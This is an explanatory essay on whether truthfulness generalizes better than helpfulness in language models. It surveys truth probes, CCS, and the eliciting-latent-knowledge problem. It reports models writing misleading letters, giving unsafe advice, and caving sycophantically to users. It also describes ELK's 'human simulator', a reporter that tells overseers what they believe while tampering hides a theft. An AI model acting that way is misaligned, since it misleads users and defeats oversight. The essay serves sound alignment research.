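# Does truthfulness generalize better than helpfulness in language models?

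## What is being compared, and what would count as generalizing better?

Companies train large language models to be truthful, helpful and harmless using a limited set of examples. People then use the models on subjects the examples didn't cover, and on questions so difficult that the people grading the answers can't tell good ones from bad. Researchers call success on such unfamiliar cases generalization, and they call the difference between the training cases and the new ones a distribution shift. Truthfulness might generalize better than helpfulness, but few studies compare the two directly, and defining a fair comparison takes some work.

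Suppose someone who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen hears that Tylenol has new side effects, and asks a chatbot to write a letter urging people to switch to acetaminophen. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests like this for 50 drugs. A merely agreeable model writes the letter. A model that only refuses avoids producing a misleading letter, but the person still thinks these are two drugs. A truthful model explains that they are the same drug and that switching would change nothing. Chen and colleagues graded each response on whether it complied and whether it explained the error, since a model could do both. All five models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly in an earlier test, yet GPT-4 wrote the letter for all 50 drugs.

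GPT-4 did exactly what the user asked. Whether that was helpful depends on what the word means.

### The four aims

The usual list of aims, helpful, honest and harmless, goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses the three words as a working definition of an "aligned" assistant, one that acts in line with human interests. The researchers chose them largely because they were simple, memorable and covered most of what they wanted. They also considered "handleable", for a system that responds to correction. They doubted that honesty was really separate from the other aims, since people value not being misled and an assistant that served their interests would be honest anyway, but they listed it because they thought it deserved its own attention.

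Their "honest" covers several things, including accurate information, well-judged confidence and candor about the model's own internal state. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separates these. A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true. It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S. It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still make false statements. For example, a model that learned a wrong drug dosage in training and repeats it is honest but untruthful. More strangely, a model can be dishonest while saying something true, as when it represents Tylenol and acetaminophen as different drugs but tells a user they are the same because the user seems to want to hear it.

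Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, in part because an honesty standard has a loophole. If developers penalize dishonesty but also reward a convenient falsehood, training can satisfy both incentives by making the model believe the falsehood. They also noted that a system that never says anything is perfectly truthful and perfectly honest, a loophole that affects many experiments.

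Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give honesty a mathematical form. Suppose the question concerns some quantity Y and the model has certain observations. The answer y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations),

where P stands for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer is just its best guess. They prove that in suitable environments, for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to work out Y, the honest answers and the truthful ones are the same. The weaker the model, the less one can lean on that result.

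All this assumes that we can find out what a model believes. Where we can't, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) works around this by asking a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent answer as its belief. It then gives the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient and checks whether the model's statement contradicts that belief. This is a sensible measure, but it still infers belief from what the model says, so a model that consistently misreported a fact would pass.

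Helpfulness can mean doing what the user asks or doing what the user needs. In its narrowest form, it is instruction-following. Askell and colleagues use a broader sense, in which an ideal assistant redirects ill-informed requests. On that reading, correcting the Tylenol mistake is the helpful thing to do, and most of the contrast with truthfulness disappears.

Doctors often face the same choice. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from an online medical forum in which the patient had assumed something false or unsafe and the clinician corrected the assumption. On a test set of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of cases, but in 73% it still gave the advice that the assumption called for. In one example, a woman who takes insulin asks how to dig a splinter out of a red, injured toe. She needs emergency care, but GPT-5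 warns her about infection and then explains how to remove the splinter. A grader who checks only whether the statements are true would pass that answer, and one who checks only whether it addresses the question might too, but a physician would not.

Harmlessness means declining to cause or assist harm. Researchers often measure it by counting refusals, but this is a crude proxy. In the Tylenol case, a bare refusal would keep the letter from being written but leave the user no better informed. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of what the model would otherwise say is true.

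### How developers train for them

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model picks up facts, grammar and some ability to reason this way, but the objective favors likely text, whether or not it is true. Evans and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

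Post-training is everything that comes later and turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a recipe that became standard. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. What a model learns about truth at this step depends on what the contractors knew and checked.

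Next comes the reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a less preferred one y₂, training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead, and the gap between two scores comes to represent the log odds that a labeler would choose the first. Each response gets a single number. Whatever the labelers felt about its accuracy, its tone and its usefulness goes into that number together.

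The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the probability the model now gives to a response and π₀ is the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalizes drifting too far from the fine-tuned model in pursuit of a high score, and β sets how heavily.

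Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and had labelers prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports some gains in honesty but describes the work as "just scratching the surface." These early projects therefore trained for helpfulness much more directly than for truthfulness. This complicates any comparison between finished assistants, since one trait may generalize better simply because it received more training.

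### Looking inside the model

Other researchers study a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers are called activations, and researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from those numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant, s = w·a + b, and a high s counts as "true". To find the weights, researchers feed the model statements labeled true or false, record the activations, and fit w to separate the two groups. If that works, w is called a truth direction, because the activations for true statements lie further along it than those for false ones.

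Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe still separates true from false statements on the new material but scores the false ones higher.

A good AUROC shows that a probe can read the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test that by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, a + αw, and seeing whether its answers change. If the model starts saying more true things, the direction probably has some causal role in what it says.

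### Several questions in one

Most people who ask whether truthfulness generalizes probably mean whether it carries over to new subjects. In a small test of this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 300 examples about common drugs, in which the right response was to reject the request and explain that two names in it referred to the same drug. They then tested the models on cancer drugs, singers, writers with pseudonyms, and places. On the cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, but only 79% of its responses gave the correct reason, so explaining the error carried over slightly less well than rejecting the request.

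Transfer to harder tasks is a separate question, and the answers to those tasks may be impossible to check. Friedl and colleagues imagine training a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who happens to be right about every training example. The model could score perfectly in training by reporting either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch, where reporting actual correctness matters most. Transfer to more capable models is also separate, because the model can change while the task stays the same, so success on a small model's easy questions doesn't demonstrate either kind of transfer.

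A general representation of truth is also different from generally truthful behavior. A truth direction might work on every subject while the model still tells users what they want to hear. The Tylenol letters suggest how this could happen, since the models could match the names but wrote as if they couldn't. A model can also answer well across many subjects when no single direction separates true from false in all of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied 16 open models and found that common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred. In some settings those probes did worse than prompting the model. Probe results are therefore weak evidence about behavior until someone connects the two, for instance by steering.

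### Why raw scores cannot settle it

Scores on truthfulness and helpfulness tests can't be compared directly, because they come from different kinds of measurement. If a model scores 90% on a truthfulness test in a new subject and 70% on a helpfulness test, truthfulness has not necessarily carried over better. Questions of fact have an answer key, but researchers mostly measure helpfulness by asking people which response they prefer, and people disagree. The labelers who trained the models of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If a share q of labelers prefers the more popular of two responses, two labelers picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 72.6% agreement puts q at about 84%. Even a model that always picked the more popular response would match an individual labeler only about 84% of the time. The reward models matched labelers whose rankings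 they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and other labelers 69.6% of the time. That looks poor next to a truth probe that scores 95%, but it is rather good transfer from one group of people to another.

A wrong answer, as judged by the answer key, may only show ignorance. Hilton writes in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that falsehoods are less ambiguous than unhelpfulness, but more likely to reflect a lack of ability than a failure to apply what training taught. Hilton therefore prefers to count only negligent falsehoods, a term from Evans and colleagues for statements that a system should have been able to recognize as probably false. Ren and colleagues similarly object that developers present tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty, when a model can do better on them simply by knowing more.

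Researchers can control for this by first checking whether the model knows the answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) asked five models medical questions and then had a simulated user push back with a false claim. It kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct, so missing knowledge can't explain why a model then gave way. This method measures only whether a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure, and leaves out everything it got wrong at the start.

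Scores can also rise because a model says less. After fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama3-8B, Chen and colleagues gave each model 20 legitimate requests, such as letters about real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Counting only the illogical requests would have shown near-perfect transfer and missed the legitimate requests that the models didn't fulfill. A fair test has to put both traits through the same shift, in the same model and with comparable training, and then measure what share of the things the model is able to get right it actually gets right. That share is one measure of how well the training achieves elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already knows or can do.

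## Why would truth be expected to generalize better?

One reason to expect truthfulness to generalize better is that a model may learn to distinguish true statements from false ones during pretraining, before anyone trains it to be truthful or helpful. To predict text well, a model has to pick up on whatever makes some continuations likelier than others, including whether the writer is getting the facts right. For example, a web page that has answered three chemistry questions correctly is more likely to answer a fourth correctly than a page whose first three answers were nonsense, so a model that can tell which answers are true will predict the next one better. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued for this reason that common ways of training can give models internal representations related to truth.

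If a feature helps with chemistry pages, court reports and travel guides, a model might learn it once and reuse it. Post-training on a few subjects would then only have to connect that feature to the model's answers, and the connection might hold for every other subject.

Pretraining also rewards a model for continuing nonsense with more nonsense, so the argument predicts a general representation of truth but not generally truthful behavior. The argument is weakest where nearly all writers share a mistake, since a model gains little there from representing the fact they got wrong. Researchers could check this by fitting a truth direction to ordinary facts and applying it to popular misconceptions. The direction should score the misconceptions as false if pretraining taught the model what is true, and as true if it taught the model what people usually write. The argument also predicts that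 the direction exists before any post-training.

### The same truth for every user

Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on who is asking. Tylenol is acetaminophen for a pharmacist, a worried parent and a nine-year-old, but a helpful explanation would be different for each of them. Truth is a function t(s) of a statement, while helpfulness is a function h(s, u) of a response and a user. An unfamiliar user is therefore a new case for helpfulness but not for truth. (The truth of "the pharmacy is open" does depend on the time and place, but not on what the user hopes to hear.)

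Truth may be a more stable target than helpfulness, but that only makes it easier to learn if the labels are accurate, and labels for truth may be less accurate than labels for helpfulness. Most people can tell whether a recipe suited them, but not whether a claim about a drug interaction is right. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton describes truthfulness as more complex to evaluate than other criteria. Hilton also saw signs in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that looked up answers on the web, that training on human judgments was breaking down as a way to make it truthful.

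Researchers could test this argument by training reward models on ratings from one group of users and then testing them on another group with the same questions. If the argument is right, scores for truthfulness should hardly fall, while scores for helpfulness should fall noticeably. This prediction doesn't apply when the users stay the same and the subject changes, which is the kind of shift most people have in mind.

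### A check that needs no labels

Truths also have to be consistent with one another. "Cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" can't both be true, and if cats are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then cats breathe air. Helpful responses don't constrain each other like this, since opposite advice can help different people. In principle, researchers could find truth inside a model by looking for something with this kind of consistency, without knowing the answers. That would be most valuable on questions too hard for people to label.

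Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It starts with a list of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). The model processes both versions, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. A linear probe then turns each set of activations a into a probability that the statement is true, p = σ(w·a + b). Training chooses w and b to minimize the average, over all the questions, of

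[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one of the two versions gets a probability of zero. Neither term contains the right answer. For the question "Are cats mammals?", some possible outputs would score as follows:

| p("Yes" version) | p("No" version) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
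|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The method needs the confidence term because a probe that always outputs 0.5 is consistent but useless. A probe that always outputs 0 satisfies the confidence term but is inconsistent. To get an answer, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). This average gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for the probe in the first row and 0.15 for the probe in the last row. The last probe therefore classifies cats as non-mammals, but it has the same loss as the first.

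CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. When testing CCS, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels and means that no probe can score below 50%. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. Joining one statement from each group with "and" always produces a false statement, so the group CCS puts it in should be the false one.

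Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%. A supervised probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and supervision. CCS probes fitted only to Amazon reviews, where the question was whether the review was positive, averaged 71.8% when transferred to other tasks, slightly better than fitting and testing on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task. They didn't run the same test for helpfulness, so the result supports the idea that truth generalizes, but not that it generalizes better than helpfulness.

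In another test, the researchers began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% correct to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have internally represented correct answers that it didn't give. But the researchers also found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

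### What else passes the check

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass the consistency test perfectly. For example, a probe could output p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. A probe could also use the feature "the user is hoping for a yes", so one that tracked only sycophancy could score as well as one that tracked truth.

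The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They took movie reviews that CCS could normally sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

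Few real datasets contain random words like "banana", so the next experiment added an opinion instead. Each prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. CCS now predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at classifying the review itself. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

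A third experiment makes that explanation less likely. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes still answered as Alice would on texts about companies, but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Simpler clustering methods mostly gave the right answers, so this failure is less general than the other two.

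Supervised probes worked well in all of these experiments, so the models' activations did contain information about truth, but consistency alone did not pick it out. Burns and colleagues' results also suggest that the consistency loss contributed little. A method that ignores this loss scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. It subtracts the activations for "No" from those for "Yes" and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. EleutherAI, a research group that developed a successor to CCS, found that its performance varied widely between runs, datasets and models.

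Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, objected to how Burns and colleagues scored CCS. They wanted to find what a model knows, but they graded CCS against the right answers. If a model has a false belief, a probe that reads the belief perfectly is marked wrong. The headline result is therefore about truthfulness, although the aim was closer to honesty.

Stricter consistency checks might help. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a method that also tested conjunctions and implications would probably rule out the banana feature. But they still expect it to confuse a model's knowledge with other people's beliefs, because those beliefs are fairly consistent too. This could be tested by giving Alice a set of false views that fit together logically. A stricter search should still recover the facts if truth has a special structure, but it should find Alice's views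 about as often if it detects only coherence.

### Reporting what people believe

Alice is a small example of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then using it to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model might contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to get it to report that information.

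Suppose the cameras are guarding a diamond. The developers add a second component, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people can check. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. As with the engineer's labels for code, the person is right in every training case, so the two reporters have identical loss. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

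Better labels don't solve this. If the labels include mistakes that people predictably make, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, so training favors the simulator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even with perfect labels, the two fit equally well, so training doesn't favor telling the truth over telling people what they believe.

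The labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so training needs another signal. An obvious candidate is a reward for some property that only the direct translator should have. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator that looks only at the footage should do badly on both. But it could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the footage, then describe that situation. Its answers would vary as much as the reward required but would still be guesses. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating directly, this strategy is also simpler and faster than translating directly.

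Much therefore depends on which reporter is simpler to learn. The case for truth needs the direct translator to be simpler.

### Would truth be simple for a model that knows more than people?

In an essay accompanying the CCS paper, Burns argued that a very capable language model would probably represent whether a statement is true. Burns imagined prompting such a model with a series of questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good predictor should continue the series with more correct answers. To do so, it has to infer that the writer gets such questions right, and Burns expected it to represent the truth of a statement as part of that inference. For similar reasons, current models represent whether a movie review is positive, often in a simple way.

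Burns accepted that the model would also represent what a human would say, but expected only a few of these truth-like features, typically between two and eight, and thought even a thousand would be manageable. Questions beyond human knowledge would help distinguish the feature for human opinion from the one for the model's own belief, because the first should be near 50% and the second should be close to 0% or 100%.

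This works when people know that they don't know. In the diamond case, the footage looks fine, so people are sure of themselves and both features would indicate high confidence. The estimate of a handful is also doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the beliefs of many political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people are useful to a model of internet text. Another critic gave a more extreme example, in which a model stores each of d unrelated facts on its own axis, as +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. Any pattern of pluses and minuses across the axes then gives a direction that is consistent under negation. Three facts give eight such directions, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The critic didn't think real models store facts this neatly, but thought they might combine larger groups of facts in a similar way.

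In a reply to the essay, a researcher who also worked on eliciting latent knowledge agreed with much of it but argued that if a single direction encodes truth, CCS would have no special advantage. Reading off that direction would be simpler than nearly any strategy for producing answers that merely look true, so ordinary training with labels should find it too. The researcher was instead unsure whether "report the truth" is simpler to learn than "minimize loss", which means using everything the model knows to give whichever answer training would reward. The researcher thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. Burns put the chance that truth would have a simple representation at 75–80%, but much of that estimate depended on developers being able to adjust the prompt or the training to make it so.

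The pretraining argument doesn't clearly favor truth. Telling the truth and giving the answer people would accept both require the model to work out what actually happened, so the two policies differ mainly in what the model reads off in the last step. Because a language model is pretrained to predict what people write, it may already have a direction for what people believe that is just as easy to read as the one for truth. It would then avoid the extra work of simulating a person's beliefs from scratch.

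An experiment can compare the two policies if the researchers know more than the labelers. They would train a model on questions that the labelers get right, then test it on questions that it can answer but the labelers predictably get wrong. A model that learned to report the truth should stay accurate, while one that learned to predict the labelers should repeat their errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a related test on models trained to make systematic errors. Probes recovered correct answers represented inside the models, even on problems harder than those used to fit the probes. This is some evidence that truth is simple to read, but it comes only from probes, tested on problems whose answers people already had.

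### Helpfulness may be simple too

The argument so far compares truth only with other sets of beliefs. Even if truth is very simple to represent, it would have no advantage over helpfulness if helpfulness were equally simple.

Language models might also learn a general representation of helpfulness. Pretraining text is full of people trying to help, in forum replies, manuals, textbooks and recipes. After the question "How do I unclog a sink?", the most likely continuation is a set of instructions. A model predicts such text better if it represents what someone asked for and whether the reply is providing it, and this is as useful for tax advice or algebra as for plumbing. The same reasoning supports a general representation of truth, and it seems about as strong for helpfulness. It may even be stronger, because writers who want to help succeed more reliably than writers who want to be right.

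The supervised fine-tuning examples that Ouyang and colleagues used seem far too few to teach a model from scratch what a useful reply looks like in every subject. The model probably learned most of that in pretraining. The same could be true of truthfulness, so the small number of examples isn't evidence that either trait generalizes better.

Whether truthfulness generalizes better than helpfulness probably depends on the kind of helpfulness. Following an instruction mostly requires recognizing what the user asked for, while giving users what they need requires understanding the person and often knowing the facts, as with the woman with the splinter. Differences between users should therefore hurt this broader kind of helpfulness more, and instruction-following could generalize to new subjects about as well as truthfulness does.

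Researchers could compare the traits directly by fitting one direction for truth and one for helpfulness, using the same number of examples from a single subject, and then testing both on many other subjects. If both generalized equally well, pretraining would give truth no special advantage, and the main reason left to expect one would be that truth is the same for every user.

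## How is a truth direction found, and does it carry to new subjects?

Researchers have tested many times whether truthfulness generalizes, by fitting a truth direction to statements about one subject and checking whether it still separates true from false statements about another. The usual starting point is Marks and Tegmark (2023). *The Geometry of Truth* studied the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta.

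### From statements to a direction

Marks and Tegmark began with simple statements built from templates. One set placed cities in countries, another gave English meanings for Spanish words, and a third compared two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They chose easy facts so that a probe's mistakes wouldn't just reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. For the false statements about cities, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have done well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

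None of these statements responds to a user. If a model says that Paris is in Egypt because someone asked for a wrong answer, Marks and Tegmark call that compliance and exclude it. Truth and helpfulness therefore never conflict in their data.

The next step is to choose a token and a layer. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labeled examples followed by the unlabeled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. They then swapped these into the Chicago prompt, one token and one layer at a time, to see which swaps made the model favor the answer "TRUE". Swaps had this effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The activations at the name probably encode the city, and those at the end of the prompt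 the answer. The end of the statement was therefore the most likely place for a representation of its truth, so they took activations from the period there. In the 13-billion-parameter model they used layer 15.

The simplest way to get a direction from these activations is mass-mean probing, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

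The more common method, logistic regression, searches for the weights that best predict the labels. The two can give quite different directions. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and a true statement adds (1, 0) while a false one adds (−1, 0). Suppose the model also adds (2, 2) if the city is famous and (−2, −2) if it's obscure. The four kinds of statement then have these activations:

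| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean score, along (2, 0) | Logistic regression score, along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous city | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, obscure city | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, famous city | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

If half the cities in each group are famous, fame averages out and the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), the direction in which truth varies. It still misclassifies half the statements, because fame also moves activations along that direction. Logistic regression finds a direction like (1, −1), which cancels fame and classifies every statement correctly. But this direction is worse for steering, because adding it to an activation is the same as adding twice the truth direction, (1, 0), and subtracting the fame direction, (1, 1). That would make the statement look truer and the city look less famous.

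Marks and Tegmark used the covariance of the activations to correct for such overlaps when they tested a mass-mean probe on the kind of data they had fitted it to. On new subjects they used the plain difference.

### Does it carry over?

In the two larger models, the truth direction carried over from number comparisons to translations of Spanish words, two kinds of statement that have very little in common apart from being true or false. Probes fitted to both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly with every fitting method Marks and Tegmark used.

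True text is often likely text, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting likelihood. Among the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the largest model gave to the text. To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to passages that had nothing to do with facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some sets where true statements are improbable. For example, the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which would make the statement false. The probes fitted to true and false statements did better across the test sets, so the models seem to represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

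Marks and Tegmark then gave the model false Spanish translations, added the truth direction to its activations at the end of each statement, and measured how far it moved toward labeling the statement "TRUE". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an intervention that raises the average for false statements to 0.56 scores (0.56 + 0.8)/1.6 = 0.85.

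| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negated versions | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, with negated versions | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
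| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.68 |

A direction found from statements about cities moved the 13-billion-parameter model most of the way to treating false translations as true. Mass-mean directions had a larger effect than logistic regression directions, as the example with famous cities suggests.

In the last row, however, a direction that has nothing to do with facts worked almost as well as the best truth direction, even though it was a poor classifier. Marks and Tegmark suspected that this happened because truth and probability match closely in the Spanish set. If so, the intervention is weaker evidence about truth than it looks, and it would be more convincing on negated statements, where truth and probability diverge. The intervention also changed only the label that the model gave a statement, which is different from changing what the model tells a user.

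### The trouble with "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had already reported a more basic problem, which is that probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions, and tested them on scientific facts. Using the last layer of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the probes classified 82.6% of the facts correctly. When the facts were negated, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

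They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that only correlates with truth in the training data. Their candidates included "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". More data can rule out the first fairly easily. The others are harder, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they're sure of, and most of those are commonly believed and in textbooks.

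Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the negation failure that keeps a general truth direction. They proposed that true and false statements differ along two directions at once. One, g, points from false to true for every statement. The other, f, reverses under negation, so it points toward the true statements among affirmative ones and toward the false statements among negated ones. The activation is then roughly

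a ≈ μ + τg + τkf,

where μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and k is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose g has length 1, f has length 2, and the two are at right angles. A mass-mean probe fitted only to affirmative statements points along g + f, because the two parts always move together in its training data. Ignoring μ, it gives these scores:

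| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | g + f | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −g − f | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | g − f | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −g + f | −1 + 4 = 3 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, although the model represents the truth of all four. If f also had length 1, the negated statements would all score 0 and the probe could not separate true from false. If f had length 0.5, true negated statements would score 0.75 and the probe would classify them correctly. Whether the probe works on negated statements therefore depends on which part is longer.

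Fitting the probe to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this. The f parts then cancel in the averages, so the direction is g alone and every true statement scores 1. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier added negated statements about companies to the training data, and accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer. But the added statements made up only about 3% of the training data, which may not have been enough.

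f might be a feature such as "close association", which Marks and Tegmark had suggested. Paris and France are closely associated, so the feature is high for both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. A model could easily represent close association without representing truth.

Truth directions transferred well to new subjects when the training data was balanced. Bürger and colleagues trained on five of six subjects at a time, each with affirmative and negated statements, and tested on the sixth. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, plain logistic regression averaged 94.5% accuracy, and their own method, which fits the directions g and f separately, averaged 93.9%. On sentences that joined two statements with "and" or "or", accuracy was lower, at 70.2% for logistic regression and 75.1% for their method. They found the same two-direction structure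 in LLaMA-2 13B and Gemma 7B.

They also found that after they removed both g and f from the activations, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it no longer worked on other kinds of statement. The model seems to have extra features that track truth within one subject. A probe fitted to that subject alone will mix these features with the general direction, so a high score on that subject is little evidence that the probe will work on others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a later paper by Bürger, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point about training data, after many of the eight existing probes it tested failed on models playing characters with false beliefs.

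### It depends on where one looks

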